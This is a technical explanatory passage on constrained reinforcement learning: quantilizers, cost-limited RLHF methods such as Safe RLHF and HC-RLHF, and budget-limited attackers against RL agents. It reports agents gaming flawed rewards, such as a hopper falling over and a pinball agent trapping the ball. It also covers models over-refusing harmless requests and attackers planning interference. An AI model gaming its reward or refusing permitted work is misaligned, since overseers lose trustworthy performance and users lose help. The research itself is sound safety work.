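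An error in measurement can be as bad as an omission. If a sensor misses half of all yard crossings at random, the designer can compensate by halving the limit. But if the sensor covers only the northern half of the yard, the robot can cross the southern half on every trip at no recorded cost. Training for reward makes this likely, because the agent can earn more reward by taking dangerous paths that have no recorded cost. Learned cost models, such as those used in language-model training, can have similar blind spots.

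A designer can learn missing costs from people who already behave safely. In inverse constraint learning, the designer supplies the reward and a set of demonstrations, and an algorithm looks for costs that would explain why the demonstrators earned less reward than they could have. A typical procedure trains an agent on the current estimate of the costs, raises the cost of whatever the agent does more often than the demonstrators, and repeats. With no costs, the robot always goes through the playground. The human couriers never do, so the algorithm gives the playground a cost.

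The demonstrations provide no evidence about dangers that the couriers had no reason to risk. Suppose a fourth route goes through hospital grounds and earns only 3. Couriers would avoid it even if it were harmless, because the slow route earns 4. If customers later pay 12 for deliveries by the hospital route, the demonstrations provide no basis for the learned cost function to exclude it.

Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour. Couriers may avoid the playground because it is dangerous, or because their vans don't fit through the gate. If they cross the yard on a quarter of trips, they may be following a limit of 0.25, or they may count each crossing as a penalty of 6 and be indifferent between the two routes. If the fast route's reward then rises to 12, the limit still allows crossing on only a quarter of trips, while the penalty favours crossing on every trip. The designer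 must also assume that the couriers were pursuing the stated reward competently, since the algorithm would otherwise infer constraints from their mistakes.

A more cautious method avoids guessing the costs. Expected cost is linear in the occupation measure, so if every demonstrator stays within some unwritten limit, any mixture of their policies does too. The agent can safely choose any such mixture, as long as the demonstrations represent the policies accurately. But expected reward is also linear, so no mixture earns more than the best demonstrator.

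### Quantilizers

An agent must depart from what its demonstrators do to outperform them, but the designer can limit how far it departs. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how often people choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks randomly from the top share $q$, in proportion to the base distribution. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base distribution includes.

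Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Since the quantilizer discards everything outside the top share and scales up the rest, $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. For any cost $h$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h]}{q}.$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. The bound applies to every such cost, including those nobody wrote down. A similar bound holds for an agent that draws ten actions from the base distribution and takes the best, because the harm from the chosen action can't exceed the combined harm of all ten.

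Taylor also proved that, among all strategies that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows. The limit matters because, if nothing is known about the harm except its average under the base distribution, the worst case puts all of it on the action whose probability the agent raised by the largest factor. The guarantee therefore depends only on that factor.

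Suppose human couriers take the slow route on 90% of trips, the yard on 9% and the playground on 1%. Each playground trip causes 100 units of harm, which the designer's cost function omits. The robot maximises reward while keeping to its usual limit of 0.25 on yard crossings and using no route more than $1/q$ times as often as the couriers do.

| $q$ | Slow | Yard | Playground | Reward | Unwritten harm |
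|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4.61 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 5.22 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 6.20 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 11.00 | 100 |

The written limit is still useful, because without it the robot with $q=0.1$ would cross the yard on 90% of its trips. The harm equals the bound of $1/q$ in every row because the playground is the most rewarding route.

Applying the rule separately at each step would be unsafe because the increases in probability multiply. With $q=0.1$, each step can make an action up to ten times as likely, so over ten steps, a sequence of actions that people choose once in ten billion runs could become almost certain. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

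The rule has to apply to whole policies instead. In a CMDP, the designer can require $\mu_\pi(s,a)\le\mu_0(s,a)/q$ for every state-action pair, where $\mu_0$ is the occupation measure of the trusted policy. This gives the $1/q$ bound for every non-negative cost that depends on the current state and action. The requirement is linear, so the designer can add it to the linear program for known environments. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies a related problem with an unknown penalty in the reward and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. With ordinary discounting, this problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

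### What happened in tests

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. Each agent's true performance was the stated reward plus an implicit reward that the agent didn't see. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the implicit reward has an upper bound. Without that bound, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations could cancel out equally large hidden harms on average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions.

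The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaws in all three games. A simulated hopper earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points forever. In Mountain Car, where the stated reward was displacement to the right, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.

The quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in every game. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games. Of the three games, the guarantee holds in theory only for pinball.

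Small amounts of data may explain part of this. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. The pinball data consisted of 380 games, so $q=0.01$ left about 4 for training. Such a network only approximates the true quantilizer, and the $1/q$ bound doesn't cover its errors.

### Comparing where policies spend their time

Occupation-measure regularisation, the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues, uses a penalty or limit on the overall difference between the two policies' occupation measures in place of a cap on every pair. One suitable measure of difference is the chi-squared divergence,

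$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1,$$

which is 0 when the two occupation measures are equal. For any cost $h$ of a state-action pair, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$J_h(\pi)\le J_h(\pi_0)+\sigma_0(h)\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_0(h)$ is the standard deviation of the cost over the pairs that the trusted policy $\pi_0$ visits. In the table's row for $q=0.1$, $\chi^2$ is 1.16 and $\sigma_0(h)$ is 9.95. The bound on the unwritten harm is then 11.7, and the actual harm is 10.

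The bound depends on the choice of divergence. The total variation distance between the same two policies is 0.25. If no trip can do harm worth more than 100, that distance only implies a bound of $1+0.25\times100=26$. A limit on total variation also lets the agent spend a small share of its time on things the trusted policy never does, however dangerous. A limit on the chi-squared divergence rules these out, because that divergence is infinite if the agent does any of them. Bounds of this type also limit how much an adversary can change an agent's costs.

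Small differences between two policies' action probabilities can add up to a large difference in where the policies go. Suppose the trusted policy always stays on the road, and the new one has a 1% chance of turning off it at every step. The action probabilities differ by only 0.01, but after 100 steps the new policy has left the road in 63% of runs. The occupation measures show this difference directly. Action probabilities are simpler to compare because an algorithm can read them off the two policies, but it has to estimate occupation measures from samples, for example by training a classifier to tell the two policies' states apart. Where it has seen few of the trusted policy's states, the estimate and the resulting bound are unreliable.

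### The trusted policy must be safe and capable

These methods bound the agent's harm relative to the trusted policy, so they allow more harm when that policy is more harmful. If human couriers regularly injure people in ways that nobody records, a robot whose behavior stays close to theirs may injure people at a similar rate or up to $1/q$ times as often.

An agent with a limited goal might also hand the task over to an unrestricted maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution, but that depends on how rare it is. If delegation occurs in 1 case in 1,000 under the base distribution and scores highly, a 0.1-quantilizer could delegate in 1 case in 100.

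The base policy also has to be capable enough that its best actions solve the problem. If it finds a good solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs $q$ to be about one in a million to find that solution reliably. The guarantee then allows up to a million times the base policy's harm. Improving on a weak policy conflicts with staying close to it, whatever the choice of $q$. The designer needs a better base policy or some knowledge of which harms to rule out.

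People also cannot fully check the trusted policy for harms they haven't thought to measure. Even if a harm is one that people would notice and it doesn't occur in 1,000 episodes, its true rate could still be 0.3%, and a 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes could raise that to 3%.

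## How are expected-cost limits used to train language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model's responses more useful. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example responses. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences by scoring each response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. If people judge helpfulness and safety together, the developer can't tell from their labels how they weighed one against the other. If safety is measured by a separate cost, the developer can set the level of safety directly by limiting that cost.

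### A decision problem with one step

In the CMDP version, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores helpfulness and a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores harmfulness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the addition of a cost model as the step that turns ordinary RLHF into a constrained MDP. With prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, the problem is

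$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL term holds the new model near it. Without this term, training tends to produce worse text that the reward model happens to score highly.

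The problem has only one step because nothing follows the response, so it needs no discount factor or flow equation. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that reward and total return are then the same. A program can still treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, but the reward and cost models usually score only the finished response. A long conversation would be a multi-step problem.

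The KL term also removes the ties that made the delivery robot's penalty useless. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose the starting model answers a risky question half the time, with reward 2 and cost 2, and otherwise refuses, with reward 0 and cost −2. With $\beta=1$ and a multiplier of 0.5, the trained model still answers half the time, for a mean cost of 0. With a multiplier of about 0.77, it answers a quarter of the time, for a mean cost of −1. Each multiplier gives exactly one policy, so a fixed penalty is enough once someone has found the right multiplier.

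### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed their *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime or self-harm. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when giving a single overall preference.

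The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(c_1-c_2)-\log\sigma(s_1c_1)-\log\sigma(s_2c_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term, from the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons, pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other. The last two push harmful responses above 0 and safe ones below it. A cost of 3 then corresponds to a predicted probability of harm of about 95%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

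Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Since training can't check every possible response, they limited the mean cost instead. They estimate it with a moving average of the cost model's scores and update the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive, but $\lambda$ recovers slowly from small values. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a mean cost 5 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by 22% when it is 1, but by only 2% when it is 0.1. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) used the same rule for models that take images as well as text.

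The researchers ran the whole process three times. In each round, the current model wrote responses, workers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model themselves (red-teaming) and added prompts that had produced harmful answers.

| Round | Limit on mean cost | Starting multiplier | Cost model ranks pair correctly | Cost model gets sign right |
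|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses in human judges' comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to beating the original model in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

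The improvement can't all be attributed to the limit, because each round also added new prompts and labels. A comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the limit. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none matched Safe RLHF with GPT-4 as the judge, though weights of 1 and 2 struck a better balance than the extremes. The right fixed weight would lead to the same policy, so Safe RLHF probably did better because the tested weights were too widely spaced or because training proceeded differently.

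Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to address another problem, over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond some score, further increases no longer improve responses and can make them worse. If several reward models score different qualities, a limit on each score can keep training from pushing it past that point. These limits apply to measures of quality instead of harm.

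### Training directly on comparisons

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the language model on the comparisons. It rearranges the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ with $\lambda=0$ so that the difference in reward between two responses depends only on the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

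A cost limit complicates this, because people compare responses for helpfulness and for harm, but never for the combination $r-\lambda c$. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve the problem in two stages. They first train a model $\pi_r$ on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. If $\pi$ is the best policy at multiplier $\lambda>0$, the formula implies

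$$c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The second stage trains $\pi$ so that these differences predict which response people called more harmful. For example, if $\beta=\lambda=0.5$ and the first response's cost is 2 higher than the second's, the odds of getting the first response rather than the second should be about 7.4 times lower under $\pi$ than under $\pi_r$. The algorithm repeats this stage as it adjusts the multiplier.

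This method trains two models instead of three, which saves memory, and a developer who already has a model trained on helpfulness can skip the first stage. On the PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA datasets, Du and colleagues report better results than SACPO, another DPO-based method, and results comparable to its variant P-SACPO, which has no theoretical guarantee. The guarantee for Du and colleagues' method on fixed data depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses that matter. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes this dependence.

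### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty $w$ that applies only when the mean cost is above the limit:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J_r(\pi)-w\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This small change solves the delivery robot's problem with penalties. If the robot takes the fast route on a share $x$ of trips, its objective becomes $4+6x-w\max(0,\,x-0.25)$. When $x$ is below 0.25, the objective rises by 6 per unit of $x$. Above 0.25, it changes by $6-w$ per unit, so for any $w$ greater than 6, the robot does best by taking the fast route on exactly a quarter of trips.

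Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty $w$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. This is because the policy would exceed the limit only if it gained at least $w$ times the excess in reward, and it can't gain more than $R_{\max}$. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, this argument needs twice the penalty.) When there is no duality gap, any $w$ above the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ keeps the best policy within the limit.

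The term "certifiable" still overstates what is guaranteed for the trained models. The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not find, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty without calculating $R_{\max}$. They also acknowledge that their limit applies to the average response, not to each one. Human evaluators preferred their method in about 60% of comparisons, but it also used a different cost model, so this result doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

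### A safety test on new prompts

Training estimates the mean cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet its limit by luck. The 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues adds a test in a method called HC-RLHF, for "high-confidence". The algorithm sets aside some prompts and trains on the rest under a tighter limit, in which the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation may not exceed $d$. It then generates responses to the $n$ reserved prompts and checks whether

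$$\bar c+\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n}\le d,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of their costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the probability of returning an unsafe model must be at most 10%, there are 4,000 reserved prompts, and the standard deviation of the cost is 5. The margin is then about 0.10. With a limit of −4, a model with a measured mean cost of −4.05 fails and one with −4.15 passes.

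In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. At the 95% confidence level, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a model above the limit.

In another experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 training examples and reserved 4,000 for the test. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Each limit had only one run. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

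The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. The test also checks only the mean, so a model can pass it and still give a few very harmful responses.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem with a method called RAD, which aims to make the new model's costs stochastically smaller than the reference model's. This means that for every level $k$, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to produce a cost above $k$. If this holds, the new model's mean cost, CVaR and every other spectral risk measure are no higher than the reference model's. Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the costs that give worse outcomes at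 least as much weight as better ones.

RAD does not impose this condition exactly. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay at or below. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

so it adds up improvements over the reference model but doesn't subtract anything where the new model is worse. The paper itself acknowledges that this quantity does not certify dominance.

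The two policies from the discussion of expected-cost limits show how much this can matter. Policy A always had a cost of 25, while policy B had a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 2,500 in the rest. If A is the reference, B improves on it by 25 in 99% of cases, so the integral is 24.75, close to its maximum of 25. The integral doesn't include B's much higher cost in the other 1%. RAD can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but even if all the weight is on the worst 5%, B scores 20 out of 25, because it has a lower cost than A in four-fifths of those cases. A second constraint that limits how far the new model's costs may rise above the reference model's would fix this.

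In the paper's experiments, RAD improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF while remaining competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that differ from the training prompts. These results suggest that RAD can reduce harm, but its constraint still doesn't guarantee that rare disasters won't happen.

### Choosing among finished responses

A developer can also apply a cost limit without changing the language model. In best-of-$N$ sampling, an unchanged model writes $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The method in the 2026 inference-time paper by Chittepu and colleagues, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), uses the score $r-\lambda c$ and finds $\lambda$ from a sample of responses. They used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each and minimised the estimated dual function

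$$\hat g(\lambda)=\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{ik}-\lambda c_{ik}}{\beta}\Big)\right)+\lambda d,$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of responses per prompt. A simple binary search finds the multiplier that minimises it. If the developer changes the limit, the search takes the place of a new training run. The drawback is that the model has to write 20 responses for every one it returns.

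The following results are for Llama-3.2-3B with the best of 20 responses.

| Limit on mean cost | Multiplier | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | infeasible |

The multiplier rises steeply near −4.5 because the model rarely generates responses with a lower cost. Selection can only choose among the responses generated, so a stricter limit requires a different model or more samples. In the middle rows, the mean cost is about 0.13 below the limit. This may be because the calculation is based on the exact policy $\pi_\lambda$, which taking the best of 20 only approximates.

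LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but its multiplier is then only a heuristic, because a response's cost is unknown until the response is finished. Most token-level methods did poorly on helpfulness in the experiments. Best-of-20 did best among the methods that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Errors in the cost model

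All of these methods depend on a cost model that makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' third cost model gave the wrong sign to about 14% of test responses, so its scores alone could not have established a harm rate of 2.45%. The crowdworkers' labels make that result more convincing. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and for its safety test, so the test protects against unlucky samples but not against harm that the cost model misses. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the preference labels for HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA, also used a cost model to measure how Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's costs.

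Whether a larger multiplier appears to make responses safer can depend on which model scores them. In an evaluation of LARA on 1,024 prompts, a separately trained cost model scored best-of-20 responses as highly harmful with no cost penalty and much safer with the calibrated multiplier. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses about the same whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings for the two have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, but the multiplier may also have removed features that cost models score as harmful without removing much actual harm, and only human labels could settle the question.

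Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith at 0.80, and a refusal to help someone steal government data at 0.70. Their own classifier scored the same replies at 0.05 and 0.35. They trained it directly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

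They also blame pairwise training. They argue that five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can raise the cost of the least safe of five safe responses above 0. This argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, which includes both responses' labels in every pair, giving twenty label terms for ten comparisons. If all five responses are safe, the label terms lower the highest cost more strongly than the comparisons raise it whenever that cost is 0 or above, so the best-fitting costs are all negative. The objection does apply to HC-RLHF and LARA, which train their cost models on comparisons alone.

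Another response is to train the language model for the worst cost function within some distance of the estimated one. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops algorithms for such problems and tests one on language-model safety. In the simplest case, where every cost score is within 0.5 of the true cost, tightening the limit by 0.5 is enough. A cost model that misses a whole category of harm can have much larger errors, and a designer who doesn't know about them will probably choose too small a distance.

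### Too many refusals

A model that refuses every request can meet a cost limit, but it is useless. The reward model is supposed to prevent this by giving refusals low scores. But if the cost model assigns high costs to sensitive topics even when the text is harmless, training under a strict limit can favor refusing a novelist's harmless question despite the low reward.

Average scores can hide this problem. Dai and colleagues' final model was more helpful overall than Alpaca-7B, but it could still have refused more harmless questions about medicines or weapons. XSTest tests for such mistakes with safe prompts that sound dangerous, and includes unsafe prompts for contrast. Pandit and colleagues' classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on this benchmark. That result is encouraging for the cost model, but the language model should be tested separately because it may learn to refuse whole topics.

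A CMDP can also limit refusals. The developer could collect prompts that people consider harmless, assign a cost of 1 to each refusal, and limit the mean cost on those prompts to 0.02. The two limits might conflict, in which case the developer would know that the model could not yet meet both.

### Limits without natural units

A mean cost of −4 is hard to interpret. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels at least tie a cost of 0 to the boundary between safe and harmful responses. A cost model trained only on comparisons has no fixed zero point, because adding the same number to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. Where zero falls then depends on details such as the network's starting weights. In the LARA experiments, the limit was −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because Llama already had a low mean cost before any selection. These limits don't show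 which model had the stricter safety requirement.

Negative costs create another problem because very safe responses, such as answers to harmless questions about cooking, can offset dangerous answers to other questions. For example, a model could meet a limit of −3 with a cost of −4 on 95% of responses and 16 on the other 5%. Separate limits for different groups of prompts would reduce this effect, although responses within a group could still offset one another.

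A cost that estimates the probability of harm is as easy to interpret as an indicator cost if the estimates are accurate on average. If the cost uses another scale, the developer can train or calibrate models at several limits, have people label a sample of responses from each, and choose the loosest limit with an acceptable share of harmful responses. The developer has to repeat this check whenever the cost model changes, because the scale changes with it.

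### Use by large developers

The main experiments with Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and LARA used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and a further check of LARA used one with 8 billion. These experiments don't show how well the methods work on the much larger models that leading companies sell.

Academic papers also disagree about how Meta trained Llama 2. The HC-RLHF paper lists Llama 2 among systems that used a safety model as a constraint, but elsewhere says that Llama 2 combined two reward models heuristically. Dai and colleagues say that Meta's approach required adjusting the weights manually. None of these second-hand descriptions mentions a numerical limit on expected cost, so they are weak evidence that a large developer has trained a model as a CMDP.

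## How far can an adversary with a limited budget change an agent's behaviour?

In the problems so far, the cost limit applied to the agent. The same mathematics can describe an attacker who wants to lower the agent's reward but has a limited budget for interfering. A defender can use it to calculate the worst damage the attacker could do. That damage depends on what the budget limits. General bounds on it are often too loose to be useful when the agent's actions have long-lasting effects.

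### The attacker's decision problem

If the agent's policy doesn't change, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. In each state the agent picks each action with a known probability, just as the environment picks the next state. Suppose an attacker can replace actions on their way from the agent to the environment. The attacker then faces an MDP whose state is the pair $(s,a)$ of the current state and the agent's chosen action. The attacker's own action is the replacement $\bar a$, and the next pair $(s',a')$ has probability

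$$P(s'\mid s,\bar a)\,\pi(a'\mid s').$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Since the next pair depends only on the current pair and the replacement, the attacker gains nothing by remembering earlier steps.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this construction to attackers who falsify states, observations or rewards. The attacker's MDP is only polynomially larger than the original one, so standard planning methods can solve it. If the agent's policy uses a finite memory, the attacker's state has to include that memory. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also uses an MDP, because an attacker with limited influence needs a plan for every situation the system may reach, not a single best intervention. Defenders can run the same calculation on their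 own systems, with the advantage of knowing the agent's policy.

A limit on expected interference turns the attacker's MDP into a CMDP. The delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route on 25% of trips and earns 5.5 per trip. Suppose an attacker can turn fast trips into slow ones, each replacement has a cost of 1, and the attacker's budget is an expected cost of 0.1 per trip. Each replacement lowers the reward by 6, so the attacker uses the whole budget and replaces 40% of the fast trips. The robot then takes the fast route on 15% of trips and earns $0.15\times10+0.85\times4=4.9$ per trip.

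The multiplier in the attacker's problem is 6, the damage per unit of budget. A security measure that halves the attacker's budget from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the damage by 0.3 per trip. The multiplier is zero above a budget of 0.25, because no fast trips remain to replace.

A limit on the expected number of interventions allows an attacker to interfere heavily in some runs and leave others alone. Many real attackers have a fixed limit on each run, such as a battery that allows only 10 interventions. An attacker who never exceeds 10 interventions also meets an expected limit of 10, so the worst damage in the CMDP with that limit is an upper bound on the damage this attacker can do.

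### What the budget limits

Researchers define the budget in several ways, which lead to different problems for the attacker.

| Budget | What it limits | Attacker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each change | Distance between the false and true signal | An MDP with fewer available actions |
| Number of interventions | How often the attacker interferes in a run | A CMDP, or an MDP that tracks the remaining budget |
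| Probability of control | The chance that the attacker has control at each step | An MDP in which interference succeeds at random |
| Detectability | How quickly a monitor gathers evidence | A CMDP, after an approximation |

One kind of budget limits the size of each change. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a false observation must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true state. This limit is supposed to keep the attack from being noticed. Russo and Proutiere (2021) argue in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* that it doesn't guarantee this, because it ignores how the system normally behaves. An error of 0.1 degrees is obvious in a sensor that is normally accurate to 0.01 degrees, while an error of 1 degree could go unnoticed if readings normally vary by 5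 degrees.

An adversary's budget can cap the number of times it intervenes per episode, as in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a budget for the whole game with one that refills at every step. In its small example, two attackers deceive two agents about their locations for five steps. The agents kept about 51% of their normal reward under the whole-game budget and 28% under the refilling one. We can't tell from these figures which budget is more dangerous, because the two tests used different rules for what an attack costs and when it succeeds. Planning made the attacks more damaging under both budgets, with the agents earning only 61% and 52% as much as they did under random attacks.

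In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has partly taken over a second agent in the same environment, such as a drone near an airport. The attacker's budget is $\epsilon$, the probability of controlling this agent at each step. Otherwise, the agent follows its normal policy. This budget suits attackers who meet resistance, and it caps their influence in every state.

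### A general bound on influence

To bound an attacker's influence without solving the CMDP, a defender can compare occupation measures. Let $\mu$ be the agent's occupation measure without the attack and $\mu'$ the one with it, counting the actions that actually reach the environment. Let $f$ be any signal, such as reward or cost, with values between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\mu')$ is the share of time that the attack moves from some state-action pairs to others. The attack does the most damage if it moves all of this time from one extreme of the signal to the other, so

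$$|J'_f-J_f|\le (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\mu').$$

For the delivery robot, the attack moves 10% of trips from the fast route to the slow one. The two routes' rewards differ by 6, so the bound is 0.6, which equals the loss from 5.5 to 4.9.

The robot has only one state, so a replaced trip affects nothing afterwards. In most environments, a changed action also changes which states the agent reaches. To bound this effect, imagine running the agent with and without the attack on the same random numbers. The two runs are identical until the attack first changes an action. Let $\delta_k$ be the total variation distance between the two action distributions at step $k$, averaged over the states that the unattacked agent reaches. The probability that the runs have separated by step $t$ is at most $\delta_0+\dots+\delta_t$. Discounting over all steps gives

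$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\mu')\le(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{k=0}^{t}\delta_k=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\delta_k=\frac{\bar D}{1-\gamma},$$

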